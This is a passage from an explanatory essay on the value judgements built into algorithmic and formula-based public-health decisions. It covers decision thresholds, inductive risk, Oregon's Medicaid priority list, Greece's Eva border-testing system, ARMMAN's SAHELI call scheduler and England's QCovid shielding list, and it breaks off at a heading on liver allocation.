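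A front also can't show trade-offs with goals its designers left out, such as giving priority to young children or the most severe diseases. Even the goals they included contain value judgements. The equity score measures how evenly *improvements* are spread, so a policy that helps rich and poor equally gets a perfect score even though it leaves the existing gap as wide as before. A policy that concentrates on the poorest scores worse, though many people who care about equity would prefer it.

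The figures in the table come from a simulation with 460,000 synthetic people. (The paper calls this 1% of the region's population, but it is 10%.) The researchers also report a real pilot, which ran throughout 2023 in Yasothon, a province of 547,000 people. Every quarter the system proposed a set of programmes, and provincial officials adapted them to local conditions. A composite health score improved by 23.1 points relative to neighbouring Roi Et, which carried on as before. The poorest fifth gained 21.3% and the richest 24.7%, which the researchers describe as balanced.

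The pilot shows that officials could use the system's proposals, but it is weak evidence that the proposals improved health. It compared one province with one other, so the gain could have come from anything else that differed between them, including the officials' own changes. The account of the pilot is also inconsistent. It describes the two provinces as having identical regional governance, yet Roi Et isn't among the five provinces it lists for the region. It attributes an approval rate of 91% to 34 interviews in one passage and to 127 in another.

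*What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?* (Carrier, 2021) similarly recommends that human advisers prepare several policy packages, each tied to a different social goal, and state the goal as a separate premise without endorsing it. An official could read a short list of packages more easily than 127 points on a graph, but whoever shortened the list would have to decide which priorities deserved a package.

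### The threshold for action

A forecast leads to action only when somebody decides how much risk is too much. Suppose a model puts the chance of an outbreak next month at 0.08 in one district, 0.15 in another and 0.30 in a third, and officials must decide now whether to close the schools in each. If they close schools and no outbreak comes, they have acted on a false alarm. If they stay open and one does come, they have missed a case. Let C(false alarm) and C(missed case) stand for how much worse each mistake is than the right choice would have been, and let p be the chance of an outbreak. Then:

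expected cost of closing = (1 − p) × C(false alarm)  
expected cost of staying open = p × C(missed case)

Officials should close the schools when closing has the lower expected cost:

(1 − p) × C(false alarm) < p × C(missed case)  
C(false alarm) < p × [C(false alarm) + C(missed case)]  
p > C(false alarm) / [C(false alarm) + C(missed case)]

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) calls this way of choosing between actions the Bayes criterion. Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so the harm of a needless closure can be set to 1.

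| Chance of an outbreak | Expected cost of closing | Staying open, if a missed outbreak is 9 times as bad | Staying open, if it is 4 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.92 | 0.72: stay open | 0.32: stay open |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 1.35: close | 0.60: stay open |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.70: close | 1.20: close |

If a missed outbreak is 9 times as bad as a needless closure, the threshold for closing schools is 1 ÷ (1 + 9) = 0.1, and two districts close their schools. If it is 4 times as bad, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2, and only one district does, even though the forecasts are the same.

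Officials who hold these two views disagree only about the middle district, where closing makes sense if a missed outbreak is more than about 5.7 times as bad as a needless closure (0.85 ÷ 0.15). A better forecast might end their argument by moving that district's risk to 0.02 or 0.60, but they still wouldn't know whose ratio was right. Leaving a threshold at a software default also involves a value judgement. A default of 0.5, for example, treats a missed outbreak and a needless closure as equally bad.

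### Does accepting a claim involve a value judgement?

The threshold rule concerns action, but the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists face the same problem when they merely accept a claim as true. His argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) runs as follows:

1. Accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so to accept one is to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
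3. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad it would be to be wrong.
4. Scientists therefore make value judgements as part of doing science.

People want to be very sure before accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but they need less certainty to accept that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Carl Hempel, another philosopher of science, later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

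For AI, one such hypothesis is that a model predicts well enough to use. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) considers a research challenge in which machine learning scored poorly at predicting people's life outcomes. If researchers wrongly conclude from the low scores that such outcomes are hard to predict, governments may pass up more effective and consistent policies. The opposite error may lead governments to expect too much of algorithms, waste public money and harm the people they meant to help.

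Jeffrey rejected Rudner's opening premise that scientists accept or reject hypotheses. He argued that they should instead assign probabilities and leave the decisions to others. In his example, how sure one should be that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus depends on whether the vaccine is for children or pet monkeys, but the hypothesis is the same in both cases. A general scientific claim may bear on many decisions, and an error would have different consequences in each, so no single standard of proof could suit them all.

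For the three districts, his advice means publishing 0.08, 0.15 and 0.30 and letting elected officials choose the ratio. If forecasters announced only "outbreak" or "no outbreak", they would be choosing the ratio themselves.

Rudner had anticipated the objection, and replied that reporting a probability of 0.15 means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.15, which again requires deciding that the evidence is strong enough. This isn't very convincing, because a person can be fairly confident of rain without accepting any further claim about how confident to be. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. Part of her case concerns how advisers have to report their results. If a ministry's form offers only "low", "medium" and "high",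 for example, somebody has to decide where 0.15 belongs.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, makes the stronger claim that value judgements enter before there is any probability to report. She examines a 1978 study by toxicologists at Dow Chemical that exposed rats to dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Over the next 12 years, pathologists evaluated the same slides of female rats' livers three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The paper industry requested the last evaluation, in which seven pathologists couldn't readily agree and decided by majority vote.

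A pathologist who classes every borderline growth as harmless will tend to make dioxins look safer than they are, which puts the public at risk, while classing them all as cancer will tend to make dioxins look more dangerous, which may burden industry with needless rules. Maine relaxed its regulation after the last count. Anyone who later used one of these counts to calculate a probability of harm would have relied on the pathologists' choices without seeing them. Hiding the dose from the pathologists would normally help, but the livers from the two higher doses showed other damage that identified them.

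Dengue forecasts also have borderline cases, because many patients with a fever never have a laboratory test. Suppose the middle district's risk is 0.15 when the training data include suspected cases, but 0.09 when they include only confirmed ones. If the threshold for closing schools is 0.1, whoever chooses which cases to include also decides whether the schools close.

Douglas argues that values can affect how much evidence scientists should demand, but never count as evidence themselves. An official who wants looser rules can't offer that wish as a reason to think dioxins are safe.

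Her argument shows that a probability isn't free of value judgements, but it doesn't defeat Jeffrey's practical advice. Officials given the figure 0.15 can still decide more for themselves than officials instructed to close, and they could decide even more if forecasters also gave them 0.09 and explained the difference. *Inductive risk* discusses a version of the value-free ideal that seems to survive the objection, since it requires only that scientists avoid significant value judgements "as much as possible" when making scientific choices.

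### When the probability is itself uncertain

Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, argues that scientists can systematically avoid value-laden decisions by stating their uncertainty openly and wording their findings with care. His example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* replies that the panel still has to "translate" scientific claims, so it doesn't avoid value-laden decisions.

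Hedging is also a matter of degree. A forecaster who puts the risk of an outbreak between 0.01 and 0.90 will hardly ever be wrong, but officials can't do much with such a wide range. A narrower range is more useful but more likely to mislead them. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue that research involves unavoidable trade-offs that no formal method can resolve, and how much to hedge seems to be one of them.

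*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) connects inductive risk with the problem that evidence sometimes fits more than one theory. The Dow study of dioxin had only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a dose that gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred. It found no significant increase in cancer at the lowest dose, which could mean that small amounts of dioxin are safe or that the study was too small to detect the harm.

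Suppose, similarly, that two models fit a district's past outbreaks equally well, but one puts next month's risk at 0.05 and the other at 0.30. Officials agree that a missed outbreak is 4 times as bad as a needless closure, which makes the threshold 0.2. If they average the forecasts, they get 0.175 and keep the schools open. But they could also use the minimax rule of the statistician Abraham Wald, which minimises the worst expected cost:

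Closing has an expected loss of 0.95 if the risk is 0.05 and 0.70 if it is 0.30, so its worst expected loss is 0.95. Staying open has an expected loss of 0.20 if the risk is 0.05 and 1.20 if it is 0.30, so its worst is 1.20.

Under the minimax rule, officials now close the schools, although neither the forecasts nor the costs have changed. Jeffrey calls this rule "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism", and whether officials should be that cautious with other people's children is a question of values. The system in the Thai study applies a related kind of caution, keeping a policy only if it would beat the existing one under the worst assumptions about people's behaviour that the researchers considered plausible.

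Daniel Weinstock, a philosopher at McGill University, calls the places where evidence runs out "gaps between data and decision". He identifies two in *Can Public Health Be Democratic?*. Science can't determine how much risk a society should accept, and it can't rank the aims of public health, such as containing COVID-19 now and preventing other illness later. He concludes that both questions require public deliberation and political decisions.

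He doesn't trust elected politicians to do this well on their own. Elections reward quick results, and they reward cures more than prevention, because successful prevention means nothing happens. He suggests learning from the consultative bodies that advise on land use and environmental impact. A similar body could work at arm's length from the governing party, though this is a proposal to explore and he offers no evidence that it would do better. For the three districts, the body could use an existing method to find out what the public values, and decide before the next outbreak how many needless closures are worth accepting to avoid a missed outbreak.

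## What happened when Oregon ranked health services by formula?

In 1989 Oregon created a body much like the one Weinstock has in mind. Its Health Services Commission, which was independent of the legislature, asked the public what it valued in health care, then used a formula, not AI, to rank the treatments the state might pay for. Over the next three decades officials discarded one ranking, built another, defended it to the federal government and revised it, so the case shows how people respond when they dislike a formula's results.

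### The first list

States run Medicaid, the American insurance programme for people with low incomes, and the federal government partly funds it. Oregon stopped paying for transplants through Medicaid in the 1980s, and Coby Howard, a seven-year-old who needed a bone marrow transplant, died in December 1987. John Kitzhaber, an emergency doctor who was then president of the state senate, opposed a motion to restore the money for about eight patients. He recalls in Willamette Week's *John Kitzhaber Is Still Fighting for His Oregon Health Plan* (2026) that he wanted to know where the next dollar spent on health care should go.

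Under the 1989 law, a commission of 11 members, including five physicians, would rank services from most to least important. The legislature would decide how far down the list to fund, but couldn't change the order. When money ran short, the state would drop services from the bottom of the list instead of dropping people from the programme.

*A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, by DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked for the state on the plan, describes how the commission ranked services. Hundreds of specialists judged the outcomes of thousands of pairs of conditions and treatments. They relied mostly on clinical experience, because few treatments had good outcome studies. The public contributed through 12 hearings, about 50 focus groups and a survey in which 1,001 Oregonians judged how much problems such as hearing loss or shortness of breath affect a person's health.

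The commission then ranked the pairs by cost per unit of health gained. Baron and Ubel (2001) give an example of such a ranking in *The desire to revise a priority list based on cost-effectiveness*. Treatment A costs 100 dollars and yields 0.01 of a quality-adjusted life year (QALY), while treatment B costs 10,000 dollars and yields one QALY. Both cost 10,000 dollars per QALY, so they tie. The same 10,000 dollars would give 100 patients a tiny benefit or one patient a large one.

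Oregonians first saw the list in May 1990. It ranked about 2,000 procedures (Perry and Hotze, 2011, *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services*). Surgery for two potentially fatal conditions, appendicitis and ectopic pregnancy, ranked about as high as dental caps for teeth with exposed or nearly exposed pulp. Correcting a bad bite caused by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. Every commissioner, physician or not, thought the order was badly wrong, and the commission never sent the list to the legislature.

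### A bad objective or bad data?

In 1991 David Hadorn argued in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* that the problem was cost-effectiveness itself. People want to save someone whose life is in danger even when the same money would produce more health elsewhere, a preference known as the rule of rescue. If Hadorn is right, people would have rejected the list even if the commission had had perfect data, because the formula had the wrong objective. Other experts blamed technical flaws and measurement error.

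*Oregon's Medicaid Ranking and Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, 1996) provides a way to test these explanations. It compares four successive lists with cost-effectiveness estimates from published economic studies and with the commission's own cost-effectiveness data. A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings have the same order, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one reverses the other.

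| List | Correlation with published estimates | Correlation with Oregon's own data |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | −0.08 | 0.99 |
| 1991 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| 1992 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| 1993 | 0.24 | −0.03 |

In 1990 the commission followed its own cost-effectiveness estimates almost exactly, but those estimates were essentially unrelated to the ones economists had published. The tooth caps therefore can't show what a ranking based on good data would have looked like, and Hadorn's diagnosis needs other evidence. He may still be right about what people want, since a cheap enough dental treatment could tie with a life-saving operation even if every figure were accurate. Oddly, the lists moved closer to the published estimates after the commissioners stopped ranking by cost-effectiveness, but never got very close.

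### Reordering by hand, and a federal veto

For the 1991 list, the commissioners sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories mainly by what the public had told them. Treatment that prevents death from an acute condition and leads to full recovery came first, followed by maternity care. Treatment that does little or nothing for quality of life came last. Effectiveness and cost determined the order within each category. The commissioners then moved individual treatments up or down "by hand" until the list matched their own judgement.

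Oregon needed a federal waiver to run Medicaid this way. On 3 August 1992 the Department of Health and Human Services refused it, citing the Americans with Disabilities Act, which had taken effect the month before. *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List* (Terdal, 2024) reproduces the department's analysis. The department objected mainly to the telephone survey, because people without a disability tend to rate life with one as worse than disabled people do, a pattern the commission had noted in its own report. Oregon's lawyers replied that the survey had only a limited effect. But when the state replaced the survey values with a constant 0.5, more than 120 services moved by at least 30 places, and one moved by 161.

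The commissioners' revisions had removed the absurdities of the 1990 list, but the ranking was still unlawful. The department objected to their judgement as well as their data. The commissioners had considered "quality of life" and "ability to function" when they ranked categories and adjusted the list by hand, and the department thought these criteria favoured people without disabilities. It also questioned particular rankings. The list placed liver transplants for alcoholic cirrhosis at line 690, below the cut-off for coverage, and transplants for other cirrhosis at line 366, above it. The department could find no medical reason for the difference.

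The commission removed the survey results. DiPrete and Coffman recall that federal lawyers would accept only two factors, whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs, although the department's written analysis allows a wide range of others. With most measures of health outcomes gone, the commissioners relied more on their own judgement. Tengs and colleagues describe the 1993 list as ranked mainly by improvement in five-year survival and by human judgement.

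This was an awkward way to remove a bias. DiPrete and Coffman write that many of the values people had expressed, including in the survey, still shaped the final list through the commissioners' judgement. If the survey was prejudiced against disabled people, some of that prejudice may have survived in the commissioners' judgement, which nobody could recalculate with a constant 0.5.

After the approved list took effect in 1994, a service's rank determined in advance whether Oregon would cover it in many individual cases. The state generally paid for services above a funding line and refused those below it, with some exceptions. In 1995 the legislature moved the line up 27 places, to 581 out of 745. The savings were modest. DiPrete and Coffman report an actuary's estimate that the funded services accounted for about 90% of what the entire list would have cost, because much expensive care ranks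 high and the plan always covers diagnosis.

### Do revisions correct the formula?

Baron and Ubel suspected that some of the mistakes in Oregon's ranking came from the people who moved services by hand rather than from the formula. They describe an earlier study in which subjects chose between two road safety programmes, one saving 100 lives for $55 million and the other saving 30 lives for $12 million. Most chose the larger programme. Similar subjects were then asked how many lives the larger programme would have to save to be as attractive as the smaller one. They usually gave a number above 100, which implies that the larger programme was the worse choice. Baron and Ubel attribute the conflict to the prominence effect, in which people choosing between options look mostly at the feature that seems most important, here the lives saved, but also take cost into account when they have to supply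 a number.

They ran three experiments online to test whether the same thing happens with priority lists. In the first, 70 people saw the cost of 16 treatments, from removing warts to emergency care for heart attacks, and rated how much good each one does. The researchers turned each person's ratings into a ranking and asked that person which treatments should move. Forty-seven wanted changes, and they tended to move expensive treatments up. The tendency was weak, with an average correlation of 0.11 between a treatment's cost and its upward revision.

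The correlation was much stronger in the third experiment, where subjects judged only the benefits and the researchers divided those judgements by cost. It was 0.40 when subjects rated benefits on a scale and 0.43 when they stated how many lives saved would be worth as much as treating 100 patients. Showing them more clearly how many patients a million dollars could treat made no difference. Subjects were undoing the effect of cost on rankings that came from their own judgements.

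The second experiment, with 66 people, however, suggests that some of the wish to revise the list does correct bad ratings. Ratings tend to exaggerate minor problems. In earlier research, people had scored life with a small hand cyst that hurts mildly about once a month at 92 on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (perfect health). Taken literally, that score makes curing 13 such cysts worth more than preventing one death. When Baron and Ubel first asked people whether a treatment did more or less than half as much good as preventing death, they gave lower ratings, and their revisions moved the list somewhat towards these more careful answers. The 1990 list also used survey ratings, so the same exaggeration may have helped to move minor treatments up the list.

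Baron and Ubel conclude that when a ranking looks wrong, officials should repeat the procedure more carefully instead of moving items by intuition. This is sensible if the inputs are wrong, but less persuasive if people disagree with the objective, which repeating the procedure wouldn't change. The experiments show that people's ratings and revisions conflict, but not which of the two a person would stand by after thinking it over. Baron and Ubel also acknowledge that the lists were hypothetical, that their volunteers may not resemble the citizens who complain about real lists, and that the rule of rescue may also play a part.

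### A formula built from the commissioners' priorities

In 2006 the commission rebuilt its method, and the new list took effect in 2008. Oregon Health Authority's *Prioritization Methodology* (2013) sets out nine categories, each with a weight. Maternity and newborn care has a weight of 100, prevention 95 and the management of chronic disease 75. Treatment aimed at changing or curing a fatal condition has only 40, below contraception at 70, so the rule of rescue counts for less in the order of categories than it did in 1991. Within a category, the score depends on ratings of the condition and the treatment:

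score = category weight × (healthy life + suffering + effects on others + vulnerability + prevention of complications) × effectiveness × need for treatment

Prevention of complications counts only in the two categories for changing or curing a disease. Cost, which had driven the 1990 ranking, now only breaks ties. The agency works through two examples:

Schizophrenia: 75 × [(8 + 4 + 4 + 0) × 3 × 1] = 3,600  
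Minor sprain: 5 × [(1 + 1 + 0 + 0) × 2 × 0.1] = 2

Few people would quarrel with that order. But schizophrenia owes much of its score to the commission's decision to class its treatment as chronic disease management. The commission put therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder in the category for changing or curing non-fatal conditions, which has a weight of 20. With that weight for schizophrenia and nothing else changed, the result is:

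20 × [(8 + 4 + 4 + 0) × 3 × 1] = 960

Schizophrenia's score falls by almost three-quarters although the illness, the treatment and every rating are the same. In its new category it could also get up to five points for preventing complications, but that would raise its score to 1,260 at most. The ratings involve judgement too. Schizophrenia gets 0 for the vulnerability of the people affected, even though that criterion covers people with "certain debilitating illnesses".

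The commission reports that it adjusted fewer than 5% of the lines by hand under this method, compared with over 70% of cases under the earlier one. Either the formula had improved or the commissioners had become more willing to accept its scores, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone.

A better fit between the formula and the commissioners' own priorities probably explains a good part of the fall. The commissioners chose the categories, ranked them and weighted them so that most services landed roughly where they thought they belonged. Their agreement with the results therefore largely reflected their earlier judgments. Putting those judgments into a formula is more consistent and easier to inspect than making thousands of separate moves by hand, but it doesn't show that the priorities were right.

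The commissioners also had less reason to object. DiPrete and Coffman expected the set of unfunded services to stay virtually unchanged under the new list. Moving a treatment from line 200 to line 100 makes no difference to patients if the state pays for both, so a commissioner could accept a doubtful ranking without denying anyone care.

The commission could have measured deference fairly easily by asking some members to rank a sample of services before they saw any scores, and others to rank the same services afterwards. If the second group's rankings were much closer to the scores, deference would account for some of the fall.

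### The end of the funding line

Oregon is still the only state with such a list, and it is about to stop using it to ration care. When the federal government renewed the waiver in 2022, it required the state to end this use by 1 January 2027. In January 2026, the federal government confirmed that Oregon could no longer grant or deny coverage based on whether a treatment was above or below the funding line, according to a letter from the state's health director to legislators (Oregon Health Authority, 2026).

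*Notice of Intent* (Wilson, 2026) presents the state's draft plan for the change. The 2026 list has 641 lines, and the state funds the first 470. From 2027 Oregon will instead define its benefits by broad categories of service, as other states do, and will cover what is medically necessary within them. The list will remain as clinical guidance on which treatments are necessary for which conditions. Some services below line 470 already meet the state's definition of medical necessity, and Oregon doesn't cover them only because it lacks the funds. The state will have to start covering them, which will raise payments to the regional organisations that manage most members' care by an estimated 0.7%. Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Health Plan (OHP) Benefit Update Project* gives treatment for fibromyalgia and tension headaches as examples of these services.

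The dispute is over how much of the old system to keep. Kitzhaber, who later became governor, argues that every state rations care, by covering fewer people, cutting benefits or paying providers less, and that Oregon at least does it openly. He fears that without the list, officials will gain power over benefits and use it less publicly. The agency replies that the commission's successor, the Health Evidence Review Commission, will keep reviewing evidence in public.

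The care organisations also want to keep as much of the list as they can. Their coalition's testimony, *There is No Need for HB 4003*, quotes federal officials as confirming that the list may still guide decisions about medical necessity. The organisations have money at stake because they pay for the care. Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update Project Workgroup Recommendations* (2025) reports that a state working group voted six to two, with three abstentions, to keep the list in some form if federal rules allowed it. The two members who voted against represented disability rights and legal aid.

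House Bill 4003, whose original version would have removed the list from state law, died in committee in February 2026. Willamette Week's *Bill to Alter Oregon Health Plan "Is Dead," Sponsor Says* (2026) reports that lobbying by Kitzhaber and the care organisations had reduced support for the bill. The agency said it would make the federally required changes without a new law, and the sponsor said legislators might return to the statute in 2027.

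In July 2026 Oregon's governor faced a $421 million gap in the next two-year Medicaid budget. KLCC's *Oregon eyes $421 million in Medicaid cuts* (2026) reports that an 18-member advisory group had met in private for six months and produced more than 40 options but had not agreed on which to choose. This looks like what Kitzhaber warned about, but Oregon had not used the list to settle such questions for some time. The funding line has not moved since 2012, and DiPrete and Coffman complained in 2007 that federal officials were reluctant to let Oregon cut benefits when revenue fell.

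Ending the funding line will also change who decides individual cases. Until now the state could refuse a treatment because of its position on the list, but from 2027 it will have to base refusals on medical necessity, which patients can dispute on appeal. In notes from a May meeting of the Sustainable Medicaid Funding Advisory Group (2026), one commenter predicts that necessity will become much harder to define and control without the list, and that administrative law judges will end up deciding it as they weigh providers' recommendations.

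## What have algorithms decided in public health programmes?

Oregon's list set in advance which treatments the state would pay for, whoever the patient was. Algorithms elsewhere have made decisions about individuals, including which travellers to test for COVID-19, which new mothers to telephone, who gets priority for a vaccine or a liver, and who may leave a railway station. Only some of these systems were AI. Greece's border-testing system and an Indian charity's call scheduler used machine learning. England's shielding list and the UK's liver scheme used statistical models fitted to patients' records, and a Californian hospital used a points formula. China's health codes drew on personal data, but officials could also change them by hand.

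### Catching cases and learning where they are

When Greece reopened to tourists in the summer of 2020, it could test only a fraction of them. From 6 August to 1 November, a system called Eva chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, who built Eva, describe it in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning* (*Nature*, 2021). Travellers filled in a form at least 24 hours before they arrived, and Eva used it to select some of them for testing. Those selected isolated for a day or two while a laboratory processed their samples.

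Eva used a form of reinforcement learning known as a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine or "one-armed bandit". A gambler who faces several machines with unknown payouts has to divide her coins between the one that has paid best so far and the ones she has hardly tried. For Eva, each type of traveller was a machine, each test a coin and each infection found a payout. Its objective was to maximise the expected number of infections caught:

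infections caught = sum over days, entry points and traveller types of (tests × share infected)

Nobody knew the share infected, so Eva had to estimate it while it was handing out tests:

1. Once a week, it sorted travellers into types. The form also asked for age and gender, but in practice Eva only used country and region.
2. Every day, it estimated the share infected in each type from recent test results, with a method that steadies the estimates for types with few tests.
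3. It gave each type a score that rose with the estimated share infected and also with the uncertainty of the estimate.
4. It allocated the available tests using these scores, making allowance for samples still in the laboratory.
5. It added the new results and started again.

The third step used the uncertainty in each estimate to balance catching cases now against learning where the virus is more common than expected. Suppose that about 4 in 1,000 travellers from country A carry the virus, and the true figure is almost certainly between 3 and 5. For country B the best estimate is 3 in 1,000, but it could be anything from 1 to 12. Testing people from A will probably catch more cases today, which researchers call exploitation. But if Eva did only that, its results would never show that B had reached 12. Eva therefore also tested some travellers from B, which is called exploration. These tests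 can look wasteful, so the designers used charts to explain them to officials.

People set the number of tests available at each port, but Eva alone decided how to use them. Greece could also put a country on a "grey list", which required its travellers to show a negative test before they came. Eva suggested candidates, but a government taskforce and the prime minister's office made the decisions, and they grey-listed ten countries that summer. Few people would dispute the objective of Eva's testing decisions, but grey-listing required officials to weigh infections against tourism because it cut travel from a country by about 39%. In theory the designers could have calculated an ideal cut-off, but Bastani and colleagues found it hard to get officials to say how they valued one against the other. The officials preferred to keep some flexibility.

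Even the testing formula contained value judgements. It counted every infection equally, whoever carried it and wherever they were going. The designers also decided not to ask travellers for their occupations because the question seemed too intrusive, although the answers might have improved the predictions.

In August and September, Eva caught an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as methods that target countries by their published cases, deaths or share of positive tests. Those published figures were nearly useless for predicting which countries' travellers were likely to be infected. In October, when there were more tests per arrival, Eva's estimated catch fell to 1.36 times that of random testing and 1.09 to 1.14 times that of the other methods.

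These comparisons are calculated, because Greece didn't run the other methods alongside Eva. If Eva tested 40% of the travellers from a region and random testing would have tested 20%, each infection Eva found there counts as half an infection for random testing. This is a reasonable way to estimate how many infections a different allocation of the same tests would have caught, but it can't show how many people in Greece avoided infection because of Eva. The paper reports the infections caught only as ratios, to protect confidentiality.

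Eva stopped in the autumn of 2020. According to Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Bastani released its code so that other countries could adapt it.

### Choosing which mothers to call

ARMMAN, an Indian charity, sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers, about 90% of whom live below the international poverty line. Roughly 22% drop out within three months. Health workers phone some women to encourage them to keep listening, but there are far more women than the workers can call. From April 2022, a system called SAHELI ("female friend" in Hindi) chose whom to call each week. Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, report on the five years they spent developing and testing it.

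SAHELI models the choice of whom to call as a "restless bandit" problem, in which each woman's state can change even when nobody calls her. A woman counts as engaged in any week when she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds. A model uses details such as her age, education and income to predict how likely she is to be engaged next week, with and without a call. SAHELI then calculates a priority score called the Whittle index, which is high when a call would achieve a lot over the coming weeks. The score is the smallest hypothetical reward for not calling her that would make not calling as good as calling.

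A simplified version with three invented women looks only one week ahead:

| Woman | Chance of listening if called | Chance if not called | Gain from a call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| Bina | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Chitra | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

If there is time for only one call, Bina gets it. Chitra is the least likely to hear the messages, but she has no more priority than Asha, who hardly needs help. SAHELI's objective is to have as many women listening as possible, for as long as possible. That makes sense if calling Chitra would change little, but a charity that cared most about the women who are hardest to reach would want a different objective. Listening is also a proxy. *Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions on Health* (2024) notes that SAHELI optimises listening and that its designers had always measured its performance by listening too.

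Unusually, ARMMAN tested its system in randomised trials. The first began in April 2021 with 23,003 women in three groups. Health workers called no one in the first group, called women in the second in order of enrolment, and called those chosen by an early version of the algorithm in the third. They didn't know which group a woman belonged to, according to *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021). After seven weeks, the algorithm's group had lost 32% less engagement than the group without calls. The enrolment-order group had lost only 5.2% less, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

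The 32% combines the effect of telephoning women with the effect of choosing which women to call. Comparing the two groups that received calls isolates the effect of the choice. The algorithm's group lost 28.3% less engagement than the enrolment-order group, but if the two methods were equally good, a difference at least that large would occur about one time in ten (p = 0.098), so the result does not meet the usual standard of one in twenty.

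A second trial, with 9,000 women, compared two methods of training the model. The older method trains it to predict each woman's behaviour as accurately as possible. The newer one, decision-focused learning, trains it to pick the calls that lead to the most listening, even if some predictions get worse. Health workers made 300 calls a week for each method over six weeks. The newer method prevented 31% of the engagement loss seen in a group that received no calls, and the older one prevented 10%. The older method had prevented 32% in the first trial, so its benefit evidently varies a good deal between trials.

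Standard statistical tests assume that each person's result is independent of the others', but in these trials, whether the algorithm picked a woman depended on who else was in her group. Boehmer, Nair and colleagues (2024) developed a method that accounts for this, applied it to the trial of decision-focused learning and confirmed the original conclusions.

The third study tested whether the calls changed anything besides listening. It covered 34,453 women, and interviewers who didn't know which group each woman was in surveyed 1,554 of them about three months after their due dates. A woman scored 1 on the calcium question if she said she was still taking her tablets. The average score was 0.31 among women whom SAHELI had selected and health workers had called, and 0.24 among similar women in the control group, whom SAHELI would have selected but nobody called. More of the called women also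 knew their baby's birth weight.

Verma and colleagues describe the improvement in taking iron tablets as significant too, but its p-value was 0.098. They highlight three questions from a survey that covered various health topics, so chance may have helped produce some of these results. The results also rely on what the women themselves reported. Because the comparison group received no calls, the study measured the effect of calling the women SAHELI picked. It didn't test whether a simpler way of picking them would have worked as well.

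Verma and colleagues say that SAHELI augments health workers rather than replacing them. Workers still handle the conversations entirely themselves, but the software sends each week's list straight to their phone app, and the published account describes no step at which a person approves the list. The research project ended in the summer of 2025, after SAHELI had reached more than 350,000 mothers. It is unclear from the 2026 account whether ARMMAN still uses it.

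### Adding people to England's shielding list

QCovid, a model developed by researchers led by the University of Oxford, used age, ethnicity, weight, postcode and medical conditions to estimate a person's risk of catching COVID-19 and then going to hospital or dying. In February 2021 NHS Digital, which managed data for England's health service, ran it on the records of people who might be at high risk. It added anyone above a threshold directly to the Shielded Patient List. These people were advised to stay at home as much as possible and, if they were under 65, were placed near the front of one of the vaccine priority groups.

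ITV News' *New shielding criteria* (2021) reported the announced figures of 1.7 million more people told to shield and 820,000 moved up the vaccine list. The Office for National Statistics later counted 1.5 million people added to the shielding list, for a total of 3.7 million.

England's Chief Medical Officer chose the threshold with senior clinicians. NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Population Risk Assessment* gives it as an absolute risk of catching and dying from the virus of 0.5%, or a risk ten times that of someone of the same age and sex with no other risk factors. They picked these levels because most people who had died in the research data would have been above them. The earlier threshold formula shows what an absolute risk of 0.5% implies:

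1 ÷ (1 + 199) = 0.005

If being on the list would save anyone who would otherwise die, listing people at this risk makes sense when missing someone who would have been saved is at least 199 times as bad as listing someone needlessly. Many people would accept that ratio, but it is a value judgement, as is the use of relative risk. A young woman whose risk has risen from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 qualifies because her risk is ten times the normal level for her age. A man of 68 with a risk of 4 in 1,000 may not qualify, although he is four times as likely to die as she is.

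NHS Digital also had to decide how to handle gaps in the records. If a person's ethnicity was missing, the program used the one with the highest risk, and if their body mass index was missing, it used 31, which counts as obese. This deliberately overestimated some people's risk. Other errors came from how clinics had coded their records. Some women who had once had gestational diabetes, which occurs in pregnancy and often goes away after the birth, appeared in the data as having diabetes.

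Doctors could correct such mistakes. NHS England's *Information on an additional cohort of patients identified at increased risk* (2021) said that they could add or remove a patient at any time, and that shielding was advice, not law. The program also skipped anyone whom a doctor had already assessed as being at low or moderate risk. But a newly added patient stayed on the list until somebody questioned the entry, because NHS Digital wanted to act quickly and spare general practitioners the work of checking each name first. Being too cautious also delayed other people's vaccines, since patients added by mistake moved up the queue.

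The Office for National Statistics tested QCovid on separate data and rated its performance as excellent. The test measured how well the model ranks people by risk, not how many lives the letters and earlier vaccinations saved. The list closed on 30 June 2022.

### Ranking patients for a liver

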